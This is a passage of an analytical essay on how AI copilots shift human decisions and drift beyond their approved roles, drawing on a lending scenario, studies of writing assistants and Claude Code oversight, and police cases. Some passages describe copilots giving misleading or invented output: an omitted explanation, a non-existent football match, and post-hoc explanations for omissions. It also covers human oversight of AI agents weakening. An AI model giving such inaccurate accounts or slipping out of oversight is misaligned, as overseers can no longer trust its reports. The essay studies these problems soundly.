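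The evidence on order is weaker. In 5.94% of cases the summary was noticeably closer to the first third of the source than to the middle. This could be a fault, or it could be good summarising if the speaker made the main point first. The models were also small or old by current standards, and newer ones may follow the source more closely.

Research on statistical risk scores, a much older technology than language models, shows how emphasis can affect a decision. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) reports an online experiment with 2,140 members of the public. About half considered applications for government home-improvement loans, which are partly a form of aid to people on low incomes. Some participants saw a score for the applicant's risk of default and some didn't. Within each group, some estimated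 the risk and others decided whether to lend. This let Green and Chen separate how large people thought the risk was from how much it counted in their decisions.

The score made people's estimates of risk more accurate and lowered the average estimate from 38.5% to 24.3%. Refusals should have fallen too, but they stayed almost the same, at 22.1% without the score and 23.1% with it. People who saw the score had become more cautious about any given level of risk. For an applicant with an estimated risk of 30%, the chance of refusal was 8.7% without the score and 18.8% with it. In a simulation based on these results, refusals fell to 14.9% when the score changed only the estimates, but were 23.2% when it also made people more cautious.

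The participants apparently didn't notice. Those who had seen a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who hadn't.

The participants weren't lenders and had no money at stake in the loans. One group estimated the risk and another made the decisions, so Green and Chen had to infer what the deciders thought. In the other half of the experiment, on whether to hold defendants before trial, the score led to fewer detentions at low risk and more at high risk, a different pattern from the loan decisions. A lender therefore can't predict from this experiment which way its own underwriters' decisions would shift. It still has reason to check, because a copilot that flags concerns on every file also draws the underwriter's attention to risk every time, and it isn't set up to flag reasons for confidence.

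### Reasons that arrive before the decision

Most of the experiments on justification use writing assistants that suggest the next words as a person types. In the best-known early one, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and the others had an assistant, built on the now obsolete GPT-3, that the researchers had set to argue one side. Writers with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as people who wrote alone.

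Participants' opinions also shifted slightly. In a later survey, 45% of those who had used the assistant that favoured social media said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The effect was about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction. Convenience explains only part of the result. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without any help and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant's suggestions. The effect on what they wrote was largest among those who finished quickly, but it also appeared among those who spent four to six minutes writing five sentences.

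In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues report the same movement towards the assistant's position in two experiments with 2,582 people in total. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the suggestions moved people more than ready-written arguments did. The researchers' explanation is that users in effect write the biased view themselves, which can lead them to hold it. An underwriter who edits a drafted reason until it sounds like her own is doing something similar. A warning may not protect her either. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* quotes the researchers as surprised that warning people before or after they wrote didn't reduce the shift.

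The effect on an underwriter could be smaller than in these experiments, where the researchers slanted the assistants on purpose and used public questions on which many people have no firm view. A lender's copilot has no standing instruction to argue for refusal, and an underwriter has a file, training and a reason to care whether the loan is repaid. But a draft memo has to give some reason, and on a borderline file like the joinery firm's, she may not have a firm view when she reads the memo.

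Forming a view before seeing a copilot's answer doesn't fully protect that view. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased algorithm's answer. They changed their own answer about a third of the time when the algorithm disagreed with them, and almost never when it agreed. Judging faces is very different from assessing loan files, but an underwriter who reads the copilot's draft first has no earlier answer to defend.

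Professionals can also learn from questioning a model's suggestions. In *The Role of LLMs in Collaborative Software Design*, Jackson, Cha and colleagues (2026) watched 18 pairs of software professionals spend up to 90 minutes designing a bicycle-parking app, with GPT-3.5 available if they wanted it. Early attachment to the model's output sometimes cut short their exploration of other designs. But the pairs also questioned its answers, which often led them to new insights about the design. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show which effect was larger. An underwriter who has time to disagree with a drafted reason could likewise come to understand the loan better.

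### What the file no longer shows

Doctors' replies to patients show most clearly how a draft affects a written record. In *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), six cancer specialists divided 100 simulated patient messages between them. They first wrote their own replies, then edited drafts by GPT-4 until they considered them fit to send. Their own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160.

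The content of the replies changed as well as their length. The drafts were less likely than the doctors' own replies to tell a patient to come in or to state what the doctor would do next, and more likely to include education and advice on managing symptoms at home. The edited replies were much closer in content to the drafts than to what the same doctors had written unaided. Agreement between doctors also rose, from 0.10 to 0.52 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

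Chen and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have adopted the model's assessment instead of using the draft to express their own, and they question whether this is still decision support. A more innocent explanation is that a doctor asked to make a draft acceptable will leave in whatever she doesn't object to, while a busy doctor's own 34-word reply may omit advice she would happily give. The longer replies could also be better for patients. Even so, anyone who read only the edited replies would take them for the doctors' own judgement, and couldn't tell that the same doctors had earlier written something quite different.

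In working clinics, how much of a draft ends up in the final message depends on whether the clinician uses it at all. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports low use in many of the pilots it covers. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* describes a hospital where clinicians chose the draft as a template in 58% of cases. The 43% who kept more than a tenth of the draft carried about 86% of it into the final message.

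A credit memo is more sensitive to this than a message, because its purpose is to record reasons. Suppose the joinery firm's memo gives the housebuilder's right to cancel as the reason for refusal. The memo would be identical whether the underwriter weighed the contract and agreed with the draft, refused because of the late payments but kept the drafted sentence because it was true, or had no particular reason until she read the draft.

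Simons and Broniatowski list documentation routines among the places where an underwriting copilot creates risk, and one of the difficult cases in their simulation is a borderline refusal with a weak justification. A person who has to write her own reasons sometimes discovers that she has no good ones. If a copilot turns the same weak case into a competent paragraph, she doesn't discover the problem.

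The copilot's framing also affects how later readers of the memo see the case. The credit committee discusses the cancellation clause and never hears about the fire. If the lender has to explain the refusal to the firm, it will probably take the explanation from the same paragraph. When the firm applies again next year, a different underwriter starts with the old memo or a new summary that draws on it. An auditor who checks whether the reasons support the decision will find that they do, since the underwriter had those reasons in front of her when she made it. If the lender studies a year of memos to learn how its underwriters weigh risk, its findings will partly reflect how the copilot framed the cases.

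### Templates and junior colleagues

People framed one another's decisions long before copilots existed. A memo template with "Risks" above "Strengths" presents every file in that order, and a checklist determines which facts an underwriter looks for. A junior analyst who summarises a file can influence the decision by all four routes, and may have a motive to do so, such as pleasing a manager who likes to lend. One objection is that a lender that accepts all this has no reason to worry about a copilot that does the same. The objection is right that reframing isn't new, and a lender couldn't write a memo without it.

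A template's influence is written down, unlike a copilot's. A credit manager can read the headings in a minute and reorder them. If a checklist leaves out fires, it does so in every file, and anyone can see the omission. A copilot selects details separately for each file, and no document states the rule by which it left out one fire and mentioned another.

A copilot differs from a junior analyst mainly in scale, because its habits of framing, like its errors, can repeat in every underwriter's files. If one analyst out of 20 habitually leaves out the explanation for a bad year, a colleague with the opposite habit may partly offset him. The lender is also less likely to find out about a copilot's habit, because underwriters who start from the same summary have less to argue about. Two analysts who read the joinery file differently will argue about it and bring up the fire.

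There is some evidence for this uniformity. The doctors in Chen and colleagues' study agreed much more when they worked from drafts, although those who answered the same message also edited the same draft, which made agreement likely. Lee and colleagues found that some language models made verdicts on the same companies more bearish, and others made them more bullish. A lender that changes its copilot's model might therefore make all its underwriters slightly more cautious or more generous without changing its credit policy. A lender does want some uniformity, though, because two similar applicants should get the same answer, and they won't reliably get it from analysts with different habits.

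It is much less clear whether a copilot's framing is harder to notice than a person's. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, only 10% of people whose views matched the assistant's suggestions noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of people whose views were opposed to them. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an earlier version of the paper by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, similarly reports that most participants were unaware of the bias. But people may be just as likely to overlook a colleague's slant, and Green and Chen's participants failed to notice the influence of a single number. The comparison with ready-written arguments comes closest to a test, since fixed text is a little like a template, but it doesn't involve a colleague. A better experiment would give underwriters the same accurate summary and tell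 half of them that a junior analyst wrote it. Without such results, the claim that copilots frame decisions more strongly than people do is mostly a guess.

A lender can still respond differently to the junior analyst's omission and the copilot's. If a supervisor finds out about the fire, she can ask the analyst why he left it out, and he may remember that he thought it was old news. If she asks the copilot, it will generate a new explanation, which may have nothing to do with why the fire was left out.

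## How a copilot's role changes over months of use

By the ninth month, the lender's underwriter had left screening files to the copilot, though she never decided to. This happened through a series of small changes, each made for a good reason and some made by her manager.

### Nine months at the lender

For the first few weeks she checks every draft against the file, and she finds no serious mistakes in the first fifty. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if 2% of drafts contain a serious mistake, and she would spot every one, she still has a 36% chance of seeing none in fifty drafts (0.98 to the power of 50). She concludes that the copilot is reliable and begins to check only the drafts that look odd. From then on she will find few mistakes whatever the true rate is, so the copilot will seem to be improving even if it isn't.

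She also starts to ask the copilot for more, such as which of its concerns matters most (in the third month) and how the credit committee is likely to see the file (in the fifth). The lender barred the copilot from making recommendations, and she never asks for one. But an answer that the committee "will probably worry about the cancellation clause" has much of the same effect as a recommendation.

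Meanwhile the office adjusts to the faster pace. Suppose a file took her 150 minutes before the copilot arrived, so she finished 15 in a 37.5-hour week. The copilot saves an hour of writing per file, leaving 90 minutes, 40 of them for reading. At that pace she could finish 25 files a week. But she now skips the reading on three files in eight, so the average falls to 75 minutes and she finishes 30. Her manager plans around that number. The team has 150 files a week, so when one of its six underwriters leaves, the lender doesn't replace him. Five people can handle the work at 30 files each, but reading every file in full would take six, so she now has to skip some of the reading she first skipped by choice.

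By the ninth month she is out of practice at building a case from the file alone, and a colleague who joined in the fourth month has never done it. The lender reviews its approval of the copilot every six months, as planned. The reviewer asks what the copilot produces, which is still summaries, lists of concerns and draft memos.

These changes can happen in a different order. If the lender cuts the time allowed for each file on the day it introduces the copilot, the underwriter checks less because there is less time, whatever they think of the tool, so a course on the copilot's weaknesses won't bring the checking back.

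### Why work moves towards its limits

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher on industrial safety, described this kind of drift in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He pictured people at work as moving about in a space with three limits: the point where the organisation loses too much money to survive, the point where the workload is more than people will accept, and the point where the work is no longer safe. Managers push away from the financial limit by asking for more output at lower cost, and staff push away from the workload limit by finding easier ways to do the job. Together these pressures tend to move the work towards the safety limit, without anyone intending it.

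People can work close to that limit for a long time without knowing it. Rasmussen pointed out that in a system with several layers of protection, a lapse in one usually has no visible effect because the others still work. At the lender, the underwriter and the credit committee can both cut back their checks in the same month, each counting on the other, without any loan going bad.

A lender that crosses the limit has less chance of learning from a failure than the industries Rasmussen studied. Crossing it at a chemical plant may lead to an explosion whose causes investigators can trace, but a lender has no such event to investigate.

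Rasmussen's model explains the direction of drift but not its speed, and it can't establish whether a particular office has drifted. Staff who depart from a procedure may have found a better one. For example, an underwriter might stop checking figures that the copilot extracts reliably. Rasmussen advised making the limit of safe practice visible and helping people learn to work near it, because stricter rules alone would leave in place the pressures that cause drift.

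### What experienced users of a coding agent do

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) shows how users' supervision of Claude Code, the company's agent for writing and running software, changes with experience. At the time, the default settings required users to approve each action, but they could switch to approving everything automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. They stopped it in about 9% of turns, or stretches of work between the user's messages, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

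One interpretation is that people oversee the agent less and stop examining actions before they happen, much as the underwriter stops opening the file. Anthropic prefers the interpretation that experienced users oversee the agent differently, letting it run, watching it, and stepping in when something goes wrong. On this view, the rise in interruptions is a sign that users are paying attention.

The interruptions are weaker evidence for this than they first appear. Users who approve each action can refuse a bad one when Claude asks, so they have less need to interrupt. When they stop approving each action, interruptions could rise even if they intervene less overall. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. In a sample classified by Claude, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in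 another 14% the user had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input.

The figures also don't track the same people over time with everything else held constant. They cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to auto-approve from the start. Some may also have simply changed a default setting that never suited them.

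Data that Anthropic released in August make the decline easier to believe, at least for step-by-step approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so a careful user would approve nearly all of them too. But Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one request per session showed a plainly dangerous command. Testers refused it about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose, and the decline happened within one session, not over months. The experiment still shows how repetition can make a check less effective even while it remains formally in place.

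Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This fits Anthropic's view that people concentrate their effort on the decisions that matter most. To choose between the two readings, we would need to know how many harmful actions experienced users catch by watching, which an interruption rate doesn't measure.

Coding is also unusually easy to supervise. A developer can run the program, test it and compare versions before anyone uses it. Anthropic says that trust may develop more slowly in law, medicine or finance, where checking an output may take a lot of effort, and that the shift in oversight may take a different form there. Slow checking could discourage people from relying on the tool, or it could lead them to check less, as it did at the lender. Claude Code may also work for many minutes, so a user can watch and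 interrupt it, whereas the underwriter's copilot produces its two pages in seconds. People in her office could well move away from approving each step too, but they have no obvious equivalent to the habit of watching and stepping in that compensates for this in coding.

### Changes that arrive with the software

Users can change a tool's role without help from its provider. Anthropic looked at the longest 0.1% of Claude Code's turns, which show how long the most ambitious users let it work alone. Between autumn 2025 and early January 2026, the cutoff for this group rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth even when new models came out, so Anthropic concludes that better models weren't the only cause. It suggests that users also came to trust the tool and gave it larger tasks, and that the product around the model improved. The figure later fell somewhat as many new users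 joined. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds throughout, so anyone who tracked only typical use would have missed the change.

A provider can also change a copilot's role in a single step. From 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans began in "auto mode". In this mode, a second AI system, called a classifier, reviews each action and blocks any that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Claude carries out the rest without asking. Users who had set a different default kept it, though some saw a message inviting them to switch. Enterprise customers had to opt in at first. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would be the default in most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans from the following week, and that it would email enterprise administrators before the change reached their organisations.

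A small firm on a Team plan might have an approval for Claude Code that reads "the developer approves every command". That could have been accurate on 13 August, but on 14 August it was false for new sessions unless an administrator or the developer had set a different default. The change required no action by anyone at the firm.

Anthropic argues that the new arrangement is safer. In its experiment, the testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89%. Anthropic was testing its own product in an artificial setting, but the gap is large. If the gap holds up in real work, the safeguard in the firm's original approval barely worked, and the update replaced it with a better one. The firm would still have reason to approve the change knowingly, because it now relies on a classifier it didn't choose instead of on its developers, who may now reasonably think that watching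 for dangerous commands is no longer their job.

For the lender, the equivalent might be a new button beside "summarise" for assessing the application, like the next step in Microsoft's lending scenario. It might also be a new model behind the same button that frames its summaries differently. The lender's approval names the product and the permitted tasks, so it would still seem to apply after either update.

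### Losing the ability to work without it

The best-known study of skill loss concerns doctors who examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight suspicious spots on the colonoscopy video. Doctors then used the software for some colonoscopies and not for others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

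If the software caused this drop, doctors who grew used to it became worse at working without it. But the study compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could also explain the result. Critics pointed out that the centres carried out nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, which may have left the doctors tired or rushed. Three months is also a short time for doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose their skill. They may have kept it but looked less hard when no software was pointing things out. The result for patients would be the same, but a doctor who noticed the lapse in effort could correct it much faster than relearn a lost skill.

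Writing a credit memo is more like students' research than like spotting a growth on a screen. In *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students at a US university, 35 of whom used language models. Twenty named a decline in their own thinking or skills as a risk, and 28 named relying on the tools too much. One doctoral student had used ChatGPT for two years to write statistical code. The student forgot how to set up a data frame, the basic table used for the analysis, and noticed only when the tool failed. On another problem, the student spent two hours prompting without success, then learned the operation from documentation and videos in thirty minutes.

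These are self-reports, and nobody tested people's skills before and after they started using ChatGPT. Some may blame ChatGPT for things they would have forgotten anyway. The student's story still shows why a loss of skill is hard to notice, because people don't need the skill as long as the tool works.

The interviews are also evidence that drift can stop or reverse. Twenty-two of the students had stopped using a language model for at least some tasks. One no longer used it to find research papers, because sorting out the invented sources took as long as a proper search. Another had relied on it to express ideas in English and needed it less as their English improved. The student who forgot the data frame now checks documentation first and the model last. That student's lab has since barred using the model to enter data or generate text.

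An underwriter may find it harder than the student to cut back. The student's problem became apparent when a graph stayed the same whatever data went into it, but nothing in a summary would alert the underwriter that it had left out the fire at the joinery firm. The student could also choose to work more slowly, while the underwriter has 30 files to finish by Friday. Even among the students, 17 justified their continued use partly by their institutions' demands, and Viana and colleagues argue that refusing the tools can mean falling behind those who use them. People may therefore keep using a copilot they no longer trust, so heavy use is poor evidence of satisfaction.

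### Derbyshire: a detective's decisions

Staff at two British police forces allegedly used a copilot beyond its approved role or relied on its output without checking it. The first force, Derbyshire Constabulary, authorised Microsoft Copilot for officers in May 2025, according to the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC, 2026), the police watchdog for England and Wales. The force's guidance covered drafting reports and summarising information, and barred officers from entering operational, sensitive or personal data.

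A detective in the force is under investigation for alleged gross misconduct. The detective is accused of using AI to create policy decisions, assess and manage risk, and justify decisions, and of entering sensitive case data. The force reviewed the officer's use of AI internally and referred the matter to the watchdog on 23 June. The watchdog opened its investigation in August, according to LBC's *Police watchdog investigating detective over ‘inappropriate’ use of AI* (2026). Nobody has made a finding against the officer, according to TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026).

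HuffPost Greece's *Βρετανία* relays an unnamed *Financial Times* source's claim that the case concerns decision logs. Detectives record their reasons in these logs at each stage of an investigation, and defence lawyers may later examine them. If the claim is right, the reasons in the logs resemble the drafted reasons in a credit memo. A lawyer reading a log to learn why the police pursued one suspect and not another needs to know whether the reasons came before the decision or Copilot wrote them up afterwards.

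If the allegations are true, the case shows that one product can go from summarising to helping with decisions while the authorisation stays the same. It doesn't yet show that this happened gradually. The watchdog is examining 13 months of use, from May 2025 to June 2026, but that period starts with the authorisation, not with a known change in use. The detective could have asked Copilot about risk in the first week or only in the last. Comparing dated prompts with the log entries might show whether the change was gradual.

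The officer might also have misunderstood the rules. In October, the IOPC (2026) warned police chiefs that officers could commit misconduct without knowing it if policies on AI were unclear, out of date or poorly explained. It asked forces to review their policies frequently and to build training around how officers use AI in practice. The warning followed several referrals and wasn't specifically about the Derbyshire detective.

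A different Derbyshire officer is under criminal investigation for allegedly perverting the course of justice by using AI to create evidential material in a number of cases. The force announced the investigation in June. Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026) reports that the force removed the officer from frontline duties and had made no arrests. A later article, Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026), says that several rape convictions are under review. We can learn little about drift from this case, because the officer is alleged to have fabricated case material, which no approval could have covered.

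### West Midlands: a match that never took place

In November 2025 the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv played Aston Villa in Birmingham without its fans, after a local safety advisory group advised against giving them tickets. A police report to the group mentioned a past match between Maccabi and West Ham that never happened. The timeline below draws on a letter to MPs from the police force's chief constable (Guildford, 2026), the chief inspector's preliminary findings in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), and PC Gamer's *UK police apologise to parliament* (2026).

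| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 September 2025 | An intelligence manager uses Copilot to find out when Maccabi last played in the UK, and emails the result to the commander planning the operation, who puts it in his plan |
| 17 September | The intelligence manager briefs the result to the first meeting of senior commanders |
| 16 October | The advisory group advises Aston Villa to give Maccabi's fans no tickets |
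| 24 October | The group meets again, with a written police report that includes the false match |
| 1 December | Chief constable Craig Guildford tells MPs that the error came from "social media scraping", and denies that the force used an AI search |
| 6 January 2026 | Guildford tells MPs, "We do not use AI" |
| 9 January | Guildford learns about the Copilot search, and later apologises to MPs |

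As the false match was passed on, people lost track of where it came from. It began on 5 September as a Copilot answer that the person who saw it could have checked against a fixture list in a minute, and by late October it was presented as fact in a police report. Each person who passed it on could assume that somebody earlier had checked it. Guildford said he had honestly believed it came from a Google search, and the Copilot result had arrived alongside a colleague's Google search.

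On 17 September, an assistant chief constable told an ethics panel that the force had already written a policy on who could use Copilot and for what, according to minutes found by The JC, a British Jewish newspaper. Training was still being planned. The same day, the intelligence manager presented the false match to senior commanders.

The evidence doesn't show that Copilot caused the ban. The group first advised it on 16 October, after spoken briefings, and Cooke found that the briefing that day didn't repeat the force's written inaccuracies. The written report still mattered, because the group's chair wanted to use it to reconsider the question. Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in it, but a police interviewee attributed only one, the false match, to Copilot. Most of the others exaggerated disorder at a Maccabi match in Amsterdam. Cooke blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information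 that fits what one already believes.

According to *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban* (Harris, 2026), a committee of MPs later concluded that Copilot had contributed more than the false match. LBC reports that the committee also criticised the force for failing to carry out "even basic due diligence". These findings could mean that Copilot played a larger part in the case against the fans, but the force itself also favoured that case. Officers who already expected trouble had little reason to question an answer that seemed to fill a gap in their research.

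Guildford has since retired. In August the IOPC (2026) announced that it was investigating him, three officers and a staff member over the planning for the match. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC has not decided whether any of them has a case to answer.

The documented Copilot search took place on a single day, so the case isn't evidence that anyone's habits changed over months. The weight other people gave to one answer did change as it moved from an email to a plan, a briefing and a report. To show drift, investigators would need to know how the force's intelligence staff had used Copilot before September, and whether they had checked its answers more carefully then.

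## Where to draw the boundary of the system being governed

If the lender retested its copilot in the ninth month, the drafts would score as well as they did on the first day. But the test would cover only the software, so it would miss that the underwriter now leaves about 11 of her 30 files unread each week, that the lender has cut a job, and that the credit committee wrongly believes she checks every draft.

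The lender therefore has to decide how much of its own office to include within the governed boundary, the line around everything it treats as part of the system it must monitor and can correct. If the boundary is too narrow, the lender can get good test results without knowing that something is wrong.

### Four possible boundaries

The narrowest boundary contains only the language model. A wider one contains the whole product, including the system prompt, the search, the filters and the screen where the draft appears. The next adds the underwriter and what she reads, checks and changes. The widest contains the whole lending workflow, including workloads, the memo template, the credit committee and the managers who set the rules. Each row of the table adds to the rows above it.

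| Boundary | Harms it adds | Evidence it adds | Corrections it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | An insurance payment counted as sales | Scores on test documents | Choosing another model |
| The product | A search that misses a bank statement; a summary that leaves out the fire | Tests of whole drafts on past files; logs of the documents the search found | Rewriting the system prompt, fixing the search, removing a feature |
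| The reviewer with the copilot | A wrong figure that she signs; six clean months that she takes for a clean credit history | Records of what she opened and edited; tests of what she catches | Training her; having her read the file before the draft |
| The whole workflow | A workload that leaves no time to read; a committee that relies on a check nobody makes | Staffing plans, committee records, interviews about how people do the work | Changing the workload, the template or the approval; stopping the use |

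For some problems, drawing the boundary around the product is enough, and nobody needs to study the office that uses it. If the copilot keeps leaving out the explanation for a bad year, such as a fire, the employee who maintains the system prompt can add an instruction to include it, then run the copilot on old files to see whether the explanation appears.

The unread files, by contrast, result from the staffing plan, which a boundary drawn around only the underwriters and the copilot would leave out. Suppose the lender draws that boundary, discovers that the underwriters skip files, and trains them to read every one. The five underwriters now finish only 125 of the 150 files that arrive each week, and after a month 100 applicants are waiting. Their manager asks them to speed up, and they start skipping files again.

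Widening the boundary makes the evidence less precise. A lender can test a model on 500 documents in an afternoon and repeat the test next month, but it can't run its office twice on the same applications with different workloads. So it still needs the narrow tests of the model, and would use them as part of governing the wider system.

### Three tests for a boundary

Simons and Broniatowski use three tests to judge whether a governance framework is aimed at the right system.

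A system passes the test of *meaning determinacy* if its purpose, role, acceptable use and standards of performance are stable enough across people and settings for the system to be governed. In the first month, everyone at the lender would have said that the copilot summarises and drafts. By the ninth, the underwriter uses it to choose which files to read, a newer colleague treats the summary as a substitute for the file, and the credit committee thinks it saves typing. This disagreement matters because the committee relies on a check that the underwriter often skips. Some disagreements of this kind are harmless, such as when two people use a spreadsheet for different purposes.

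*Closure* means that actual use stays tied to the system's intended purpose, its design and the criteria by which the organisation judges it. Suppose 60 of a lender's 1,000 files contain a problem that should change the decision, and the copilot flags 45 of them. An underwriter who reads every file may still find the other 15, but one who reads only the flagged files will miss them. The copilot performs identically in both cases, so the lender's scores don't change when underwriters start reading only flagged files. But closure has failed, because the copilot is now being used for screening, which the lender never approved and has no standard for. Catching 75% of problems may be good enough for a drafting aid but far too low for a screening tool.

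A boundary passes the test of *boundary containment* if it includes the sources of risk, the harms, the evidence, the means of correction and the authority to use them. In the case of the unread files, a boundary around the model includes none of these. A boundary around the underwriter and the copilot includes some of the evidence but leaves out the staffing plan and anyone who could change it. A boundary around the whole workflow includes all five elements.

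Moving the boundary mainly helps with containment. A lender that drew the widest boundary in the ninth month would still fail on closure until it tested and approved the copilot for screening or got its underwriters reading again. The tests also have no natural pass mark. Simons and Broniatowski score each from 0 (weak or absent evidence) to 2 (strong evidence), but two managers could easily disagree about whether a purpose is "stable enough". A lender would probably learn more from asking its staff the questions than from calculating a score.

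### Finding out who controls what

Rasmussen's model explains why an office drifts, but the lender also needs to know who could stop the drift. Safety engineering offers one way to find out. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) argues that many accidents happen because nobody adequately controlled how a system's parts worked together, even though no part broke.

The basic unit of Leveson's analysis is a feedback loop. A controller, which may be a person, a team or a program, acts on a process and uses feedback from it to update a picture of the process's state. If the picture is wrong, the controller can cause harm while doing its job exactly as intended. She also assigns each controller a responsibility, the authority to take certain actions and some form of accountability.

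The underwriters' manager is a controller in this sense. The manager sets the number of files per person and gets a weekly count of finished files as feedback. The manager assumes that each underwriter reads and finishes 30 files a week. The count can't correct this mistaken assumption, because a memo counts the same whether or not the underwriter read the file.

Leveson illustrates the method with a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were warming up a reactor after maintenance when the heating liquid reacted with the catalyst pellets inside and released gas. An automatic device shut to keep liquid out of the flare, which burns off waste gas. This also trapped the gas, and the reactor exploded. The safety devices had worked as designed. The operators looked responsible because they had raised the heat when it was already too high and hadn't responded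 to alarms, but nobody had trained them to start up the plant, they had no reading of how fast the temperature was rising, and they thought alarms were normal during a start.

The catalyst is the closest parallel to role drift. Tests had shown that it didn't react with the heating liquid. Its composition later changed, but nobody repeated the tests, and everyone went on relying on the old result. The lender's approval also relies on something that used to be true, that underwriters read the files. At Moerdijk, an investigation confined to the reactor and its operators would have left out the people who could have ordered new tests.

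System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) turns this idea into a procedure. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) sets out four steps. Analysts define the losses they want to prevent and the system's boundary, draw the control loops, identify actions that could be unsafe, and work out how each could happen. For the lender, one loss is refusing a sound borrower for a bad reason. One unsafe action is setting a workload of 30 files when there is time to read fewer than 19, which could happen because the manager sees only the weekly count.

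Analysts can also apply STPA to a system already in use, according to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies the method to advanced AI. Most experience with STPA comes from aviation, defence and car-making, where engineers can measure speed or pressure directly. A lender cannot directly measure how much a summary influenced a decision. The analysis can show that this feedback is missing, but somebody still has to find a way to collect it.

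### A procedure for drawing the line

STPA sets the system boundary in its first step, but the lender may not know at the start where its problems come from. It can draw a provisional boundary and move it later. The four steps are to map the work, trace each output to a decision, mark where feedback and authority lie, and extend the boundary until a correction can reach the cause of the problem.

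#### Map the work

The map should come from the people who do the work. *Documenting Deployment with Fabric* (Jorgensen, Brogle and colleagues, 2025) maps 20 AI systems in use in fields such as finance, healthcare and local government. The maps were made in interviews of about 45 minutes, where usually one researcher asked questions while another drew a flowchart that the practitioner could correct on the spot. Some practitioners realised only partway through that their system contained more than one model. The mapping also revealed gaps in oversight. In a tool that assesses older people's movement from video, a physiotherapist checks the first model's output, an animated skeleton, but nobody checks the risk report that the second model produces.

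These maps wouldn't necessarily reveal role drift. Jorgensen and colleagues classified each system by whether a person *can* affect its final output. The lender's copilot would therefore have their highest level of human oversight in both the first month and the ninth, because the underwriter could always rewrite the memo. To catch drift, the lender's map has to show what she usually does. Jorgensen and colleagues also had no way to verify what practitioners told them, but the lender can interview the underwriters separately from the employee who maintains the copilot and compare their answers with records of which files they opened.

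#### Trace each output to a decision

The copilot produces summaries, lists of concerns, draft memos and answers to questions. The concerns affect what the underwriter asks the applicant. The draft memo goes to the credit committee and into the file that next year's underwriter will read. The current underwriter's questions about what the committee might think don't appear in the memo, but the copilot's answers may influence it. Whether anyone reads the file now depends on the summary, and the approval doesn't mention that decision.

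Tracing has to continue after the first user passes the output on. In the West Midlands case, a map that ended with the intelligence manager who ran the search would have shown one person's unchecked fact but none of the later points where someone else could have checked it.

#### Mark feedback and authority

The lender then lists what each person can change and what they find out.

| Person or group | Can change | Sees | Doesn't see |
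|---|---|---|---|
| Underwriter | What she checks; the memo | The draft, and the file if she opens it | Problems in files she never opened |
| Her manager | Each underwriter's workload | The number of finished files | Which files she read |
| Credit committee | The loan decision | The memo | Whether the reasons began with her or the draft |
| Employee who maintains the copilot | The system prompt; which features are on | Drafts and complaints | How much the drafts count in decisions |
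| Head of lending | Staffing; the approval; whether the use continues | Weekly volumes and loan losses | Skipped reading, unless somebody reports it |

The table shows why the drift went on for so long. The underwriter knows that she skips files but can't change the staffing, and the head of lending, who can, doesn't know that files are being skipped.

#### Extend the line

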